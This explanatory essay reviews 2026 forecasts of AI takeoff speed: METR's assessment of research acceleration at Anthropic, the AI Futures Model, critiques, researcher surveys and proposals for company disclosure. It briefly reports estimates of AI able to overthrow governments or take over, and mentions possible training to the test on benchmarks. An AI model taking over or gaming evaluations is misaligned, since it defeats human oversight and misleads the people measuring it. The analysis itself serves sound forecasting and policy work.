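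The forecasters looked for their mistake in the model's settings and structure, including how it handles AI coding just short of full automation. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. They had wanted to publish quickly, and thought any errors were very unlikely to undermine the main result.

### Who else moved

Cotra's simple extrapolation to superintelligence within a year assumes that acceleration compounds, so that if researchers can now do a year's work in a month, better AI should soon let them do it even faster. The result depends on how fast the pace rises. If progress stays at twice its old pace, the next 12 months will bring two years' worth. If the pace doubles every six months from there, they will bring a little over four years' worth, and if it doubles every three months, almost eleven. One year of data from one company isn't enough to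 tell these cases apart reliably.

Paul Christiano, who defended slow takeoff in 2018, now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's (2026) interview, *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives his lower estimate for an actual takeover, and quotes him on the laboratories' work on better algorithms, saying "I think they should stop that right now." The two estimates are compatible, since AI could be capable of taking over without doing so. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his view as a 50% chance of disaster if development continues at full speed. Christiano could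 hold these views and still believe in gradual takeoff, because a gradual acceleration can still finish very quickly.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, has also changed his view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes expecting superintelligence by 2030 as "a wild claim". He still argues, as he had for a year and a half, that models lack basic abilities to learn and that this limits how productive they are. He also still thinks it naive to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it could do all white-collar work.

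### Who held back

Some forecasters predict slower progress. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo in late November, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) puts Kokotajlo's figure above 50% and reports that both thought the difference fairly small. They differ more on full automation. Erdil's median is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

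Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many of the people who revised their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing their own pace, and that some of them were now overreacting.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the most detailed dissent, though Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings. One of its objections concerns the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats experts at everything, which the AI Futures Model represents as more of the same kind of progress. People with later forecasts usually expect a shortage of data from other fields to hold AI back at that step. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds.

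Tadepalli also tests the reported uplift by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. In Tadepalli's formula, making each researcher seven times as fast is worth about as much as hiring 50 times as many. If the sevenfold figure were right, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing frontier AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Under the same formula, that answer implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would raise overall progress by only 10–12%.

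This is a better question than "how many times faster are you?" because it makes people think about what they would lose. But OpenAI's researchers compared new AI with older AI, so their answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. They also work for a different company. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly higher than 1.3.

Google DeepMind's recovery is another reason for doubt. Six months earlier, its best public model was far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but its Gemini 4 models have since largely caught up. If a company's progress depended mainly on having the best AI researchers in-house, the leaders should have pulled further ahead. Tadepalli concedes that their unreleased models may still be ahead.

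### How much the assumptions decide

The longest-running criticism concerns the assumed shape of the time-horizon curve. In the AI Futures Project's original 2025 model, AI could do all of a company's coding in January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon was easier than the last, and in September 2028 if every doubling was equally hard. In the December 2025 model with Kokotajlo's settings, assuming equally hard doublings delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

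A shrinking doubling time has such a strong effect because it makes the horizon infinite by a fixed date. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, that date is five years away, whether the horizon starts at one minute or one day. The blogger titotal made this kind of assumption a main target of a long critique. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says some of the points helped the modellers build the replacement. They still prefer the accelerating curve because they expect AI to eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which would require an infinite horizon. That is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it gives little indication of when. The shift to coding uplift in August made the curve's shape matter less.

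Uplift's own weakness is a lack of data. The doubling time starts from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, seven months apart. In the first, a group chosen for heavy use of the company's coding agent reported a median speed-up of 1.25. In the second, the average was 4. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later model was above trend, and Kokotajlo used five, partly in deference to colleagues' impressions. With a two-month doubling time, an Automated Coder would have been less than nine months away instead of 21. The modellers reply that staff may well exaggerate, but that a constant exaggeration would not create a trend.

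Personal judgement also affects other parts of the forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. A simpler version of the model, by Thomas Kwa, still relies on such judgements. Published by METR in February, it has only eight parameters and gave 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Kwa based it on the AI Futures Model, so the later date came from similar assumptions and older data.

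Naam objects to the evidence behind the forecasts. At 80% reliability, the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times as long as those that OpenAI and Google report for their staff's real work. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a far smaller gap, with horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a half to a third of METR's. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, though Redwood's is only one forecaster's impression.

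Naam also calls Anthropic's redactions of METR's report irresponsible. They are a serious problem for the November forecasts, because Lifland and colleagues name the report as their biggest reason for changing their forecasts. The staff surveys, the automation levels and much of the data on uplift per capability point used in their other methods also come from Anthropic. The agreement of several methods on 2027 is weaker evidence when one company supplies most of the inputs. Three methods had also agreed in August, and the group was still surprised three months later.

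### *AI 2027* against events

In the best-known forecast, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a month-by-month story of how AI might automate coding early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later because the range of possible dates extended much further after 2027 than before it.

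The early predictions did fairly well. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, found that the scenario's mid-2025 events were running about a month late. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the forecasters Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on one programming benchmark was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%, but OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that the scenario puts in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August the group's estimate of the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. The scenario's account of mid-2026 was less accurate, since China had not merged its AI projects into a single national effort.

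Meanwhile, the model behind the scenario turned out to have errors. It didn't properly account for ideas getting harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. Correcting how the model treated automation added about two years. Slower growth in compute and staff, experiment compute that the old model had left out, and new parameter estimates each added about a year. Together, these changes moved the median forecast for full coding automation from early 2027 to the end of 2031. Over the next eleven months, new evidence reversed most of that shift.

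Forecasters have also underestimated progress. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow down within a year or two. Redwood Research's forecaster expected the time horizon on easily checked tasks to be about four times METR's, but later raised the estimate to about 20 times. But Redwood's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged that Anthropic's prediction of AI that could match top experts by early 2027 was unlikely to come true, and that date is now close.

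The scenario's record is least clear on the boost that AI gives to AI research, which matters most for takeoff. In early 2026 the forecasters estimated that this boost was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, partly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting value. In November, using METR's figure, they estimated that it was five months ahead of the scenario. AI became more useful to researchers in between, but the forecasters also switched from their own estimates to an outside assessment whose key evidence they could not see.

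## Which parts of the debate need computer science, and who is qualified to judge?

Computer scientists are best placed to answer some of the questions about takeoff speed, but the rest need economists, statisticians and people in other fields. Hardly anyone is an expert in all these fields. AI companies also hold the most useful data, which most experts can't see.

### Questions for computer scientists

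Whether small experiments predict what will work in large models depends on how neural networks behave. Researchers can't work this out from theories of economic growth and have to train models of many sizes to find out. For example, they trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at many sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage widens with scale.

An engineer can also tell which software improvements work with a company's existing AI model and which require training a new one. Models of takeoff usually leave out this distinction because they represent software quality as a single number and treat every doubling alike.

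Interpreting a benchmark gain also takes technical knowledge. In a pilot study by METR (2025), one forecaster thought AI would probably beat people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, and expected some training to the test, perhaps unintended. Someone without technical training could raise the same concern, but checking whether it happened to a particular model requires someone who can examine its training data and its attempts at the tasks.

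Computer scientists can also say which parts of AI research a program can check. A program can easily measure whether a change makes a model cheaper to run, for instance, but would have much more difficulty measuring whether a research direction is promising. Computer scientists are not better placed than others to judge this for other kinds of work, and an architect would know better than they do whether a program could assess a building design.

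### Questions for other fields

If each AI improvement takes more research than the last, progress fades unless the research workforce grows fast enough to keep up. Knowing how neural networks work isn't enough to predict whether progress will fade. Economists studied this problem in other industries long before they applied it to AI.

But economists sometimes need a technical answer before they can use their own methods. Whitfill and Wu got opposite results on how easily labour can substitute for compute, depending on whether they counted raw compute or near-frontier experiments. Economic theory can't determine which to count, because the choice depends on whether small experiments are informative, and that is a question for computer scientists.

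The choice of scale belongs to measurement theory, the study of what a score can show. Two engineers could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether progress is accelerating, because one measures it by time horizons and the other by success rates. Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their test for self-sustaining acceleration. They multiply the research productivity that each capability point adds by the number of points that better algorithms add. Dividing every point into ten would cut the first number to a tenth and raise the second tenfold, so the product would stay the same.

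### Does writing 90% of the code make research ten times faster?

Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts as a miss. At Anthropic, the share passed 90% in September 2026, according to the company's securities filing. Even if people write only a tenth of the code, research is not necessarily ten times as fast.

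A statistician would ask whether the total amount of code has stayed the same. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code passed 80% by May 2026, and that in that quarter the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. If AI's share were exactly 80%, people would still have been writing 1.6 times as much code as before. If it were 90%, they would have been writing one-fifth less.

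A computer scientist would ask what the code does and who checks it. Suppose AI saves much more time than in those figures, cutting the coding in a 100-hour project from 40 hours to 10, most of them spent checking. The project now takes 70 hours, so the researchers are about 1.4 times as fast.

An economist would add that researchers also need chips. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, multiplying labour by 1.4 multiplies research effort by only the square root of 1.4, or about 1.2. If better algorithms supply half of the growth in effective compute, overall progress is about 1.1 times as fast. That gain shrinks as ideas get harder to find, unless AI keeps becoming more helpful.

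Someone trained in measurement would then ask what is rising 1.1 times as fast. Here, effective compute is doubling 1.1 times as often. The same improvement might look bigger or smaller on a benchmark.

These objections defeat the argument, but its conclusion could still be partly right. Cotra also estimates that the labour uplift at Anthropic is about tenfold, and she worked back from overall progress without using the share of code.

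### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven of them worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

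People can consider something a serious risk without expecting it to happen. In 16 of the interviews, people raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 people with such doubts still considered automated AI research a top risk.

Researchers at the AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce a groundbreaking idea, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will be groundbreaking.

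There is a good case for trusting the people closest to the work. A former company researcher told the interviewers that people inside remember that the arguments others made two and four years earlier turned out to be false. A current researcher named a threshold that an outsider would probably not know to watch for, which is whether a model can rank its own answers. Until it can, people have to do the ranking, and progress is limited by their time.

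But both groups work in places that reward particular opinions. Interviewees said that believers in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies. Sceptical interviewees added that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. One PhD student said that anyone in academia who brings up an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that academics who don't criticize an idea look as though they don't know enough.

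The sample probably leans towards people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through contacts and recommendations. One author devised the categories alone, and Claude, Anthropic's model, sorted participants' positions for the charts.

A larger panel showed less of a divide. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2025 pilot with METR, regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy. Its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between these groups' forecasts. That may be because the panellists already follow AI closely, whatever their training. Designing surveys also takes expertise. The institute revised its launch report because it had wrongly framed a question about what panellists themselves would later conclude.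 The blogger titotal has published a full explanation of the error.

A confusing question can mislead even people with technical knowledge. The survey that gave dates of 2047 and 2116 for two nearly identical milestones had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had presented work at leading AI conferences, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

### Specialists against good forecasters

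Another way to judge the experts is to compare them with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. In 2022 the institute collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists on subjects including AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. The results so far appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On the 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and specialists in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. On AI, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened, but the superforecasters' were much lower:

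| What happened | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of maths problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same rapid improvement in language models was behind all four results, so they are not independent. Multiplying the four ratios as if they were favours the specialists by about 65 to 1. If the results amount to a single observation, the ratio is only between two and four to one. Anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have done well over those years, with or without technical knowledge.

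Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. That is a warning about expert judgement in general, but it doesn't help much with takeoff, because such a rule can never predict a change in the trend. The forecasters who were more accurate on these questions also didn't share any particular view of long-term risks.

In later surveys, specialists still sometimes underestimated progress. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But the test had only 15 problems, so that score was only about three problems above the 2026 forecast.

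By spring 2026 the superforecasters had come to expect slightly faster progress than the experts did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both groups expected the 80% time horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR published an estimate of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

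Some forecasts underestimated the speed of AI progress, but Epoch AI found that most of one survey's median predictions for 2025 were close. The median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The largest error was on the security benchmark Cybench, where the prediction was 20 percentage points too low.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat, and company leaders mostly overestimated it a little. Developments the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger shows a worse record, with only one of five settled predictions coming true, but it selects the loudest claims and counts predictions that came true late as failures.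 It also includes computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's much older forecast that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete, which also overestimated the pace of progress.

If METR's estimate is right, even specialists in AI research underestimated the acceleration of 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, but METR's figures imply that AI alone was making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast by October. At the low end of the range METR considered plausible, Greenblatt would have been right.

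AI systems may soon take over much ordinary forecasting. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions. Wilson (2026) found no significant difference between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. But many takeoff questions are conditional, such as whether progress would triple if AI could do a month-long research project, and Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

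### Expertise and access

METR's researchers knew a great deal about AI before they examined Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, they hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. They changed their minds because they saw internal data, which they couldn't have obtained by studying more computer science.

People with that kind of access usually have a stake in the answer. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, now expects AI research to become fully automated. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he calls this a "reluctant view" because the implications are so large. Cunningham and colleagues cite his estimate of a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could build its own successor without help. Clark has seen evidence that most readers haven't, but Anthropic also benefits when investors expect rapid progress.

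A company's interests can lead it to understate progress as well as overstate it, so readers can't just discount what insiders say. If regulators might step in once research accelerates, a company has a reason to report less acceleration. METR concluded that Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration, although that doesn't establish a motive.

Todd's comparison partly supports Mowshowitz's view that people should have believed the companies sooner, since company leaders predicted only slightly faster progress than occurred. But outsiders who trusted the companies because of their recent record still couldn't tell when that record had stopped being a good guide. Anthropic's redactions of METR's report left much of this problem unsolved, and Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

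The gap in access may widen. In Field and colleagues' interviews, 17 of the 25 researchers expected AI companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twelve mentioned competitive advantage as a reason, and ten mentioned limited compute.

### What companies could disclose

Both Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues list data that would help outsiders judge:

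| Data | Who asks for it | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Cunningham and colleagues | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers | Both | Returns to research effort |
| Staff numbers by seniority and role | Cunningham and colleagues | How fast human research labour is growing |
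| Share of research advances that AI produces | Both | How far automation has gone |
| Randomized trials with more and less capable models | Cunningham and colleagues | How much each gain in capability helps research |
| Use and oversight of AI in important research decisions, and any incidents | Chan and colleagues | Whether people are losing control of the process |

A single missing figure on how spending is divided can matter a lot. Cunningham and colleagues calculate growth in research effort by averaging the growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending. They assume that staff, experiment compute and algorithmic efficiency all roughly triple every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. They leave out growth in the compute used to run AI researchers because they don't know its share of spending and think it is probably still low.

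But the compute used to run AI researchers is growing very quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If a company spends 10% of its research budget on running AI researchers and this input grows 100-fold in a year, research effort grows 4.3-fold instead of threefold, and *r* falls to 0.76. For acceleration to sustain itself, each capability point must then raise research productivity by 20% rather than 15%. If the share is only 2%, *r* falls only to 0.94. The formula assumes steady growth, so it isn't accurate for such a jump, but the example shows why economists want to know the share.

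Cunningham and colleagues chose measures they think companies could publish. Chan and colleagues propose standardized reports to governments and outside auditors, which might include information too sensitive to publish. They also suggest placing auditors inside some companies, as American regulators do at nuclear power stations. They say existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to measure. Chan's co-authors include Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so some of the people asking for the data work for companies that would have to provide it.

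Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed also favoured transparency, but they were divided over "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response. One objection was that a precise limit, such as a benchmark score, becomes a less accurate measure of the danger over time.

More data might not make experts agree. According to a workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, they start from different assumptions about how AI research works and may therefore interpret the same evidence differently. The report still recommends better access to indicators.

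METR's 2025 pilot suggests that evidence of what AI can do could narrow some disagreements about takeoff speed. Its eight AI forecasting experts, only one of whom had a doctorate in computer science, gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast for some two-year period before 2029. Ten superforecasters gave 8%. When METR asked both groups to suppose that AI could outperform people on open-ended, month-long research projects, the experts gave 20.5% and the superforecasters gave 18%.

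The two groups disagreed much more about the effects on society. For extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median estimates were above 18% and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups' estimates rose when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained.
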